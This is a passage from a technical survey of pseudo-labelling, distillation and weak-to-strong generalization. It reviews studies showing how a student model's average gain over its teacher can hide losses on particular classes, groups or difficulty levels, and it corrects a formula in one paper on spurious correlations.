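Later work found uneven effects in newer networks. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) distilled a vision transformer into a smaller one on ImageNet. At the highest setting in their main tests, average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.0%, and 426 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average. About 50 would be expected to do so by chance, and the 426 include classes that improved. Distillation also narrowed some gaps between groups. On a hate-speech dataset, the largest difference in error rates between gender groups fell from 4.8 points to 1.3, below the teacher model's 1.6.

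*Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (Kim, 2025) attributes the failure of ordinary distillation on data with rare classes to teachers that favour common ones. *SiNGER* (2025) reports that a large vision transformer's uncertainty about rare species carried over to its student, which sometimes did worse than a small model trained without a teacher.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining can reverse the pattern. In *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP*, Menghini, Delworth and Bach (2023) used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to label images for its own further training. On average, accuracy rose by 22.85 points on the classes where CLIP had been weak and fell by 0.3 points on those where it had been strong.

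How they chose the pseudo-labels mattered as much as the pretraining. They took the same number of images for every class, instead of every image above a confidence threshold. When they trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features with each approach, average accuracy was similar. But the threshold favoured the classes that were already strong, while taking equal numbers raised accuracy on the weak classes and lowered it on the strong ones. A drawback of taking equal numbers is that it relies on the classes being about the same size.

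CLIP can still fail on a class if the text describing it doesn't match its images well. According to *Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP then gives that label to the wrong images, and accuracy on the class stays low after training. The average gain may also be too small to justify the risk. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that tuning a pretrained vision model on the few labelled images alone often worked as well as semi-supervised learning.

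A language model can train on its own answers by majority vote, answering each question many times and using the most common answer as the label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small mathematics model on 500 problems. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest. No level lost accuracy, and the gains shrank steadily as difficulty rose. Baseline accuracy did not predict the gains, since the middle level started highest, at 36.3%, but gained 20 percentage points less than the easiest.

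The vote explains why. A model that is right only a quarter of the time can still produce correct labels if its wrong answers are scattered, because the right one may still be the most common. What matters is whether the majority is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. If the model's chance of being right differs from one half by γ, then with m votes the chance that the vote goes against the model's usual answer is at most:

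e^(−2mγ²)

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another. If the majority of 101 votes sets the label, the label is wrong at most 13% of the time on the first question and at least 87% of the time on the second. Adding votes makes the first label more reliable and the second less so, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which kind of question the model is answering. In the paper's experiments, training also made the model worse on some problems that its majority vote had originally solved.

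Filtering out wrong answers doesn't remove the imbalance. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on its own answers, keeping only those that matched the true ones. The easiest problems supplied 51.1% of this training data and the hardest almost none.

### Baseline accuracy as a warning sign

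A low baseline is therefore a reason to check a group, but a poor predictor that it will lose. Zhu and colleagues found classes that started below 30% and improved. Islam, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution*, found the largest gain in the hardest class. With one type of classifier, F1 rose from 12.5 to 26.3 for adware, but by only 0.8 for harmless apps. But they reported results by class only for the setup with the largest overall gain. With a random forest, pseudo-labelling lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points when labels were scarcest. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels within each group and the way the method selects them are probably better predictors.

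Either measure requires trusted labels that the model has not trained on. AdaAlpha needs a held-out set to estimate the teacher's accuracy on each class, and Lukasik and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for that purpose on the standard image datasets. With 25 labels per class, a fifth is five images, so one mistake changes the estimate by 20 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues could track accuracy on dogs because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 labelled test images, 40 times the 250 labels in their balanced run.

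Measuring a group's accuracy to within about 10 points either way takes up to 96 trusted labels. The eight Jigsaw groups would need up to 768, nearly twice the 400 used for training. Finding the examples to label would add work. Toxic comments about Latin people make up only 2.5% of the original data, so a random sample would need nearly 3,900 comments to include 96 of them. A developer who had these labels could also score the semi-supervised model on them, and so measure any loss directly instead of predicting it from the baseline.

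## Language models trained on labels from smaller language models

In weak-to-strong training, a large language model learns from the guesses of a smaller, less accurate one, rather than from its own guesses as a semi-supervised model does. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023 to study a problem developers expect to face later. Developers train chat models on human judgements, but people may be unable to judge the work of a model much more capable than they are, such as a million lines of complicated code. The team could not test that directly, so they used a small model in place of the human.

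Each experiment has three training runs, for the teacher, the student and the ceiling, and the PGR formula uses the score from each. The team trained the teacher on trusted labels for half of the data, then used its predictions on the other half as the student's weak labels.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had been pretrained on text but not yet trained to chat. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

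### Results in three domains

Burns and colleagues used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They turned each into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Developers use such predictions to score a chatbot's replies during training.

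| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; can pass 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

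Language models trained on a smaller model's labels nearly always outperformed the smaller model, but the gain was smallest in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

The remedies also varied in how well they worked across tasks. Bootstrapping, where each model labels data for a slightly larger one, helped on chess but made little difference on the language datasets and none in reward modelling. In reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the chatbot replies, without the preferences, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

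The language result is also a median over 22 datasets. The ten lowest PGRs could all have been lower without changing the median.

### The confidence loss

Plain training pushes the student towards the teacher's answer even when the student would have given a better one. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answer into the training target:

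target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 or 0. The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the teacher gives a message a 30% chance of being urgent, but the student leans towards "urgent". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training now strengthens the student's answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly worsened the performance of smaller students, and on some datasets it lowered accuracy.

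The same formula can override a correct label. If the teacher rightly gives a message a 90% chance of being urgent and the student leans towards "routine", the target probability for "urgent" is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23. The confidence loss therefore helps on slices where the student's first guess is better than the teacher's label, and can do harm where it is worse.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in GPT-4o-mini. The researchers couldn't change the model's training formula, so they gave each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. The student became more accurate but picked up less of the style the teacher was supposed to pass on.

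The method also has difficulty with rare classes. It sets the cut-off for the student's own answer so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits balanced datasets. If only one message in 100 were dangerous, the same setting would treat 49 harmless ones as dangerous. A developer could move the cut-off, but Burns and colleagues report poor results from confidence losses on highly unbalanced data. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement from the confidence loss in a later test on harmlessness data with GPT-2 models, using a much smaller α of 0.2.

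### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its teacher, separately for questions the teacher got right and questions it got wrong. On yes-or-no questions, these two rates determine the student's gain:

student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = (1 − w)(1 − B) − w(1 − A)

Here w is the teacher's accuracy, A is how often the student agrees with the teacher when the teacher is right, and B is how often it agrees when the teacher is wrong. The first term counts the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects, and the second counts the teacher's correct answers that the student gets wrong.

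Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The student corrects the teacher's errors on 15% of all inputs and gets wrong 7% that the teacher got right, so its accuracy is 8 points higher. But if those new errors all fell in one subset with 10% of the inputs, they could include every input there that the teacher got right.

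With plain training, the student's overall agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the student must have copied some of the teacher's mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on the teacher's mistakes. In a few of its best results, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which for yes-or-no questions means the student rejected more than half of the teacher's mistakes.

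Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This may not hold for human teachers. The students were pretrained on a huge amount of human writing but were never pretrained to imitate small language models, so they may reproduce human mistakes more easily.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. It couldn't have been memorizing repeated examples, so it was probably learning the teacher's pattern of mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language datasets.

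Choosing when to stop training requires trusted labels, and the best stopping point for average performance may be too late for a subset where the teacher's mistakes are easy to learn. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar decline when larger models learn to predict text from smaller ones. The student outperformed its teacher only when training data was limited, and fell back to the teacher's level when there was enough data.

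### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

To test whether the pattern of mistakes matters, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers to serve as teacher and student, using the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher.

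When the researchers instead made the labels equally inaccurate by flipping them at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. The researchers then added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They repeated the comparison with full language models, using sets of labels that matched a real teacher's accuracy but had different errors. In each set, they flipped the labels on one of these groups:

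- random questions
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the questions where the ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model most confidently got right.

PGR varied widely between these sets. The students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the label errors were random. When the labels came from a real teacher, students often improved at first and later copied its mistakes. They started copying errors much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts.

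The longest-prompt test is close to a test of slices. If the teacher is wrong 30% of the time, it mislabels the longest 30% of prompts and labels the rest correctly. A student that learned this pattern perfectly would score 0% on the long prompts, 100% on the others and 70% overall, for a PGR of 0. The paper reports overall PGR and agreement for this test, but not separate accuracy for the long prompts.

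In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every prompt as if it were the user's opinion. The average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

Training on weak labels may improve a student's internal features even when the student gives wrong answers. After training a model on weak labels, Burns and colleagues used trusted labels to fit a simple classifier to its internal features. The classifier's accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 72% for one fitted to the original model's features and 82% for a model fully trained on trusted labels. A developer with some trusted labels might be able to correct the student's answers without retraining the whole model, though the average doesn't show whether this would work on a particular subset.

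### Correct labels that cover only easy cases

A model can also do worse on one subset than on others when every label is correct. Lichess rates the difficulty of its chess puzzles by how often people of different strengths solve them. Burns and colleagues trained models only on puzzles rated below a limit, with the correct moves as labels. They varied the limit from 800 to 1,300 and counted puzzles rated 2,000 or more as hard.

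After this training, the models' average accuracy over all test puzzles was higher than before. Accuracy on hard puzzles stayed about the same or fell slightly. The models often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, well beyond the training range, but did worse on the hardest ones.

The student did slightly worse on the hardest puzzles after training than before, although no teacher's mistakes were involved. Weak labels could have the same effect if a teacher is reliable only on easy cases and the developer discards the rest.

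Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this on six benchmarks of language tasks. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. A model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty β with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

In one study, researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, trained a model on the correct answers in one bin and tested it on the others. Accuracy improved most in neighbouring bins and less in distant ones, where it sometimes fell below the model's accuracy before training. These losses occurred both when models trained on easier questions were tested on harder ones and when the order was reversed. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions.

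Some bins were small, with 117 questions each in the science benchmark ARC, so individual results are noisy. Kordi and colleagues also found little relation between how difficult questions are for people and how difficult they are for models. A human difficulty rating, such as the one for chess puzzles, may therefore miss the questions where a model is most likely to fail.

Results from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, are more mixed. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), small models trained on the three easier levels of a mathematics benchmark did about as well as models trained on all five, with about 45% of the training steps. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) tested a model on 15 competition problems after training it on easier ones. After training on the easiest subset, the model solved five problems, the same number as before training, but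 it had gained some and lost others. Training on the hardest subset raised the total by only one, to six.

### When correct neighbours outweigh wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when a student model corrects its teacher's errors. Suppose a rule labels every film review containing "incredible" as positive, so it mislabels "an incredible waste of time". A similar review that says "a horrible waste of time" will have the right label. A student that treats the two reviews alike can't match both labels, and if enough similar reviews are labeled correctly, it does best to ignore the wrong label.

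The explanation has two requirements. Wrongly labelled inputs need enough correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, and the student must be robust, meaning that it gives neighbours the same answer. For a group of inputs with the same true label, Lang and colleagues prove that:

student's error ≤ 2αr / (1 − 2α) + d + α(1 − 3c/2)

- α is the share of the group's labels that are wrong. It must be below one half.
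- r is the share of inputs where the student is not robust.
- d is the share of inputs where the student disagrees with the weak labels.
- c measures how well neighbours connect the two kinds of input. Any large enough set with a share u of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among more than a share cu of the wrongly labelled ones.

The result holds only if r and d are small enough. If 20% of the labels are wrong, c is 0.8, and the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with 20% of the labels, then its error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2), or 16%, compared with its teacher's 20%. A more general version of the result allows the student to give different answers for some neighbours.

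Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using labels from a rule that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained text model.

| Reviews labelled by the rule | Estimated c | Rule's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

This is a small example of an average gain hiding a loss. At these error rates, the student beats the rule overall as long as negative reviews make up more than about 22% of those it labelled. But it does two points worse than the rule on positive reviews, where the connection between neighbours is weaker. That figure comes from the worst of five runs, so the student may have matched the rule in others. The loss could also partly reflect a tendency to call more reviews negative.

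### A slice where every label is wrong

The theorem guarantees little for a slice whose labels are all wrong. Suppose the receptionist had marked every calmly worded emergency as "routine". Taken alone, this slice has α = 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, and it contains no correctly labelled neighbours. A student that calls all these messages routine fits the labels perfectly and is also robust, so training doesn't push it towards the correct answer.

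Any correction has to come from outside the slice. Suppose the calmly worded messages make up a share s of all emergencies and are the only ones with wrong labels, so that α = s. The theorem then limits the student's error across all emergencies, but all of that error could fall on the slice. Dividing the limit by s gives a limit for the slice itself. For a student that is robust everywhere, it is:

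error on the slice ≤ d/s + 1 − 3c/2

A student that got every emergency right would disagree with exactly a share s of the labels, so the limit would be 2 − 3c/2. When c is 0.85, the value for the negative reviews, the theorem guarantees only that the error on the slice is below about 73%. When c is 0.5, the limit is above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing, though the student might still do well.

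The nearest neighbours of a calmly worded emergency may be routine messages, which the receptionist has correctly marked "routine". A robust student will then give the emergency the same label as its neighbours, so robustness makes this error harder to correct.

A student can lose more relative to its teacher on a slice that is only partly mislabelled than on one that is fully mislabelled. Suppose the student gives every input in an isolated slice whichever label is more common there. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the student corrects them all, but if 60% are wrong, its accuracy falls to 0%, compared with the teacher's 40%. With a ceiling of 90%, the slice's PGR in the second case is (0 − 40) / (90 − 40), or −0.8.

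If the teacher labels every case in a subset of a yes-or-no task wrongly, it scores 0% there, and the student can't score lower than that, even if the student would have got every case right before training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarizes theory for linear models, which also predicts that students correct their teachers' errors unevenly, with errors persisting in the features that teacher and student share.

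### Later experiments and the missing slice results

More recent methods can recover almost all the benefit of trusted labels on average. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal state whether the teacher's answer was right, then kept only the labels the network rated most reliable. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter based on the teacher's confidence, but it helped only when the labels were very inaccurate.

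In one experiment, a student with 13 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 1 billion. The scores are averages over five question-answering benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 0 |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 74.7% | 0.83 |
| Student trained on filtered labels | 80.9% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on trusted labels | 81.2% | 1 |

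The unfiltered labels gave a PGR of 0.83, but the student would have scored 0.81 with no training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the student's starting point, which gives 12% for the unfiltered labels and 96% for the filtered ones. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with much weaker teachers even scored below the same model before training.

Filtering removes the cases where the teacher seems unreliable, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter favours easier examples. If filtering removes most of a slice, the student may end up like the chess models that trained only on easy puzzles.

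Other experiments have had less success. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from training on weak models' answers to school mathematics problems. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), learning from smaller teachers during pretraining improved models' accuracy on later tasks and their predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, became worse at predicting text like its training data.

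*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives the most detailed breakdown of any open replication. The student scored 71.9% on questions that the teacher got wrong but the ceiling model got right. It also gained more from training when its initial mistakes differed more from the teacher's.

Burns and colleagues never reported the results that would settle the matter:

- They did not score subjects, types of wording or groups of people separately within a dataset.
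- They did not separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones in reward modelling.
- They did not break down the chess results by difficulty for students trained on weak labels.

They plotted each language dataset separately but replaced the names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell which four of the 22 datasets test ethical judgement.

The later experiments above don't fill these gaps, since they report averages over benchmarks or sort questions by difficulty or by which model was right. The AI agents that raised PGR to 0.97 on chat preferences also optimized for a single average. Burns and colleagues had trusted labels for every test question, so they could have measured results on each subset if they had a way to sort the questions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), however, separates out a minority group and varies its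 share of the teacher's and student's data.

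## Image classifiers whose weak teacher saw too few of a rare group

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2026), Liu, Dong and Lei run weak-to-strong training on image classifiers instead of language models and measure both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group.

Their main example is Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear over water and most of the landbirds over land. The original training set contains:

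| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these photographs and wrong on every photograph in the two small groups. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that ordinary training can lead to such shortcuts because it minimises the average error, which gives the common groups more influence on the model.

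Liu, Dong and Lei treat the two unusual combinations as one rare group. They vary the group's share of the labelled data that trains the teacher (written here as ℓ) and its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher then labels for the student (u). A developer often can't change the teacher, but may be able to choose which unlabelled images to collect.

### Two formulas for the error

The theory covers a simplified case where the models predict a number instead of a class. Each input has core features, which determine the answer, and group features, which only indicate whether the input belongs to the common or the rare group. In Waterbirds, these would roughly be the bird and whether its background is typical. Both models can represent the correct rule exactly, so their errors come only from noisy labels and limited data. The student is stronger because it represents the groups with no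 more features than the teacher, and usually fewer.

Let t be the rare group's share of the test data. The first theorem gives the teacher's squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, when the training set is large:

teacher's error = σ²γ × [p + (t − ℓ)²r]

- σ² is the amount of noise in the labels that train the teacher.
- γ is the number of core features divided by the number of labelled examples, so it falls as the teacher gets more data.
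- p is one plus the number of group features the teacher uses. Each extra feature gives the teacher more chances to fit noise.
- r is how far apart the groups are in the teacher's features: the squared distance between their centres, divided by the variance within each group.

The teacher's error therefore grows when the test data contain a different share of the rare group from its training data. The second theorem gives the student's error:

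student's error = σ²γ × [q + |(u − ℓ)m + (t − u)m′|²/s² + ε]

- q replaces p and is never larger. It is lowest when the two models represent the groups in different ways.
- m is the difference between the group centres in the teacher's features, and s² is the variance within each group, so r = |m|²/s².
- m′ is the part of that difference that the student's features also capture.
- ε is the error from having a limited number of pseudo-labels. It approaches zero as their number grows.

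If the shares u and ℓ are equal, the term with m disappears, and a student with enough pseudo-labels does at least as well as its teacher. If they differ, that term remains no matter how many pseudo-labels the student has.

The formula is simplest when the two models' group features don't overlap at all, so that q is 1 and m′ is zero. With unlimited pseudo-labels, it becomes:

student's error = σ²γ × [1 + (u − ℓ)²r]

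In this case the student can't copy the part of the teacher's answer that depends on the group, so it learns an average of the teacher's answers over its own training data. The teacher is most reliable near the average of the data it learned from. The student therefore inherits the least error from the teacher when the rare group makes up the same share of its training data as of the teacher's.

Liu, Dong and Lei use this case to show how a student could fail. Suppose the rare group makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test data. The teacher's error is then σ²γ(p + 0.01r) and the student's is σ²γ(1 + 0.09r), so the student does worse if r is greater than 12.5(p − 1). For a teacher with one group feature, p is 2, and the student does worse when the group centres are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. More pseudo-labels would not help, because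 the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

### A mistake in the test mixture

The example depends on a formula that doesn't fit the paper's definition of the test data. In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Liu, Dong and Lei define t as the probability that a test input belongs to the rare group. The error on such a mixture must be the weighted average of the errors on the two groups. It should therefore change in a straight line as t rises, but their formula contains t squared.

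With p = 2 and r = 20, for instance, the formula gives a teacher error of 5.2 on the common group and 9.2 on the rare one, in units of σ²γ. An even mixture of the two should give 7.2, but the formula gives 2.2, which is lower than the error on either group.

The mistake is in how the paper calculates the average squared group features. In a mixture, the rare group's contribution should be multiplied by its share, but the paper multiplies it by the square of the share. Its formulas would be correct if every input lay partway between the two groups instead of belonging to one of them. The paper's simulations agree with its formulas, as they would if the simulated inputs also lay between the groups.

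Repeating the calculation with the share itself gives:

teacher's error = σ²γ × [p + (t − ℓ)(1 − 2ℓ)r / (1 + ℓ(1 − ℓ)r)]

student's error = σ²γ × [1 + (u − ℓ)²r / (1 + ℓ(1 − ℓ)r)]

The student's formula again assumes unlimited pseudo-labels and no overlap. It also assumes that the student's own features barely separate the groups. The table compares the two versions for the 40% and 10% example, again with p = 2 and r = 20.

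| Test data | Teacher, published | Student, published | Teacher, corrected | Student, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common group only | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Rare group only | 9.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Half and half | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

In the corrected version, the student has lower error than its teacher on both groups and therefore on any mixture of them. The result for the even mixture also holds for larger r, because the mismatch adds at most 0.07/0.24, or about 0.29, more to the student's error than to the teacher's, while having fewer features to fit lowers the student's error by at least 1 relative to the teacher's. The example therefore doesn't show that a student can fail with unlimited pseudo-labels. The broader prediction still holds, since the student's error is still lowest when u equals ℓ.

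### Results on four image datasets

The experiments use real classifiers, so they don't depend on the formulas. Liu, Dong and Lei tested all ten pairs of five pretrained image models (ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE), with the less accurate model in each pair as the teacher. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the final layer.

| Dataset | Common combinations | Rare share of original training data |
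|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds over water, landbirds over land | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Faces of young women and old men | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object, each on a background typical of its class | 0% |

The researchers built BG-COCO from two existing image collections. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group, because its balanced version gives each object a random background.

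The teacher learned from balanced data, half of it from the rare group, in one set of tests and from data with the original imbalance in the other. The researchers then increased the rare group's share of the unlabelled data and measured how the student's gain over its teacher changed. The teacher stayed the same within each comparison, so any change in the gain is a change in the student's accuracy. The table shows in how many of the ten pairs the gain changed in the predicted direction.

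| Dataset | Balanced teacher: average rose | Balanced teacher: worst group rose | Biased teacher: average fell | Biased teacher: worst group fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

Average and worst-group accuracy mostly moved together. With balanced teachers, both rose for every pair on Waterbirds. On BFFHQ, one pair improved in average accuracy but not in worst-group accuracy, and on BG-COCO, one pair improved only in worst-group accuracy.

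The counts for biased teachers imply a few more exceptions. On Waterbirds, at least one pair lost accuracy on the worst group but not on average. BFFHQ and BG-COCO each had at least one pair for which only average accuracy fell.

These counts compare students trained on different unlabelled data, so they don't show whether a student did worse than its teacher on the worst group. The paper plots the students' gains over their teachers, averaged across pairs, but doesn't count the pairs in which the student beat its teacher on average but did worse than its teacher on the worst group. That count would be the most direct evidence of an average gain hiding a loss.

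The test data also make such a case harder to find, because half of the test images come from the rare group and a loss there has a large effect on the average. Suppose a student gains 2 points on the common group and loses 10 on the rare one. Its average falls by 4 points on a balanced test but rises by 1.4 on data where the rare group has its original 5% share.

### Why balancing the unlabelled data can backfire

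Balancing the data is a standard remedy for a neglected group, and balancing the unlabelled data helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data. When the teacher was biased, balancing usually reduced the student's gain, even on the worst group. The gain was positive on all four datasets when the unlabelled data had the original imbalance, and it generally shrank as the rare group's share rose towards one half.

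The likely reason is that the extra images come with bad labels. A teacher that has seen only 56 waterbirds on land will probably mislabel many others as landbirds. Suppose it labels 95% of the common group and 50% of the rare group correctly. If 5% of the student's images come from the rare group, about 7% of its labels are wrong. If half of the images come from the rare group, about 28% are wrong, and most of these wrong labels match the background, so the student can learn them easily.

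The corrected formulas predict the same effect. With the rare group at 5% of the teacher's data, p = 2 and r = 20, the errors are:

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| Student, 5% rare in unlabelled data | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student, 50% rare in unlabelled data | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Balancing the unlabelled data triples the student's error on both groups. The student is still far better than its teacher on the rare group, but is now worse on the common one. On test data where the rare group has its original 5% share, the teacher's average error would be 2.0 and this student's would be 3.1, so the average would hide the student's large gain on the rare group.

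Each student has the same error on both groups, so only comparing the second student with the teacher would show that the student does worse on the common group.

According to the published theory, the best value of u differs from ℓ when the student's features also separate the groups and overlap with the teacher's. In simulations where ℓ was 10%, the best value of u rose from 10% to 34% as the student's features separated the groups more strongly. These figures rest on the published formulas, so they are only a rough guide. In practice, a developer would also need group labels, or a good substitute, to control u.

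### Retraining on confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei propose a remedy that doesn't use group labels in training. The developer trains the student on all of the teacher's labels, then retrains it on the teacher's labels for only the examples on which the student is most confident. In the tests with a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, they kept 20% to 60% of the examples.

The second round of training uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that limits the influence of labels the student finds implausible. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability P, the loss is:

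loss = (1 − P^k)/k

The setting k lies between 0 and 1. As k approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which grows without limit as P approaches 0. With k at 0.7, the loss can't exceed about 1.43. At this setting, a label that the student gives a 1% chance has about 4% of the influence on training that it would have under ordinary cross-entropy.

The table shows the average improvement over the student's accuracy before retraining. The figures are relative, so an increase from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

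| Dataset | Balanced teacher, imbalanced unlabelled data: average | Worst group | Biased teacher, balanced unlabelled data: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting. The other three had relative losses of 1.4% on BFFHQ and of 3.1% and 3.5% on BG-COCO. All three combined a biased teacher with balanced unlabelled data, and one of the two models was always MAE. The paper tabulates worst-group results only as averages over pairs of models, so individual pairs may have lost worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the method improved average and worst-group accuracy more than the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues had used on language models.

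With a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the confident examples came almost entirely from the common group. Liu, Dong and Lei consider this an advantage because it brings the student's data closer to the teacher's mix and removes many wrong labels. Their results support this, since worst-group accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower on Waterbirds, 3.7 lower on BFFHQ and 5.4 lower on BG-COCO when they retrained on all the examples.

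But a method that improves a group's accuracy by discarding most of that group's examples relies on the student learning the right rule from other groups. A bird looks much the same over land as over water, so the student can learn to recognise it from the common group. A calmly worded emergency, however, may share little with an obvious one, so the method could discard the few correct labels the student needs.

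The method also needs some trusted labels. The researchers searched for the best share of examples to keep and the best value of k, and when they needed validation data, they set aside a fifth of the balanced test data. On Waterbirds, that fifth is about 360 correctly labelled images, with equal numbers from each group. Assembling such a set requires knowing which group each image belongs to.

### Teachers from a different source of data

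The rare group's share is only one way the teacher's data can differ from the student's. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, study larger differences, such as those a radiologist faces with scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, then used it to label images for a student built on DINO, a much stronger pretrained model.

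On more ordinary photographs, the student was 66.8% accurate and its teacher 54.9%, a PGR of about 0.61. The researchers then used ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 19 types of corruption, and treated each type as a separate task. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19.

They also tested three datasets with natural changes of source. iWildCam has animal photographs from automatic cameras, and the student's images came from new locations. Camelyon17 has tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW has satellite images from different periods. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

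| Dataset | Teacher | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss | Student, RAVEN | Student, trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
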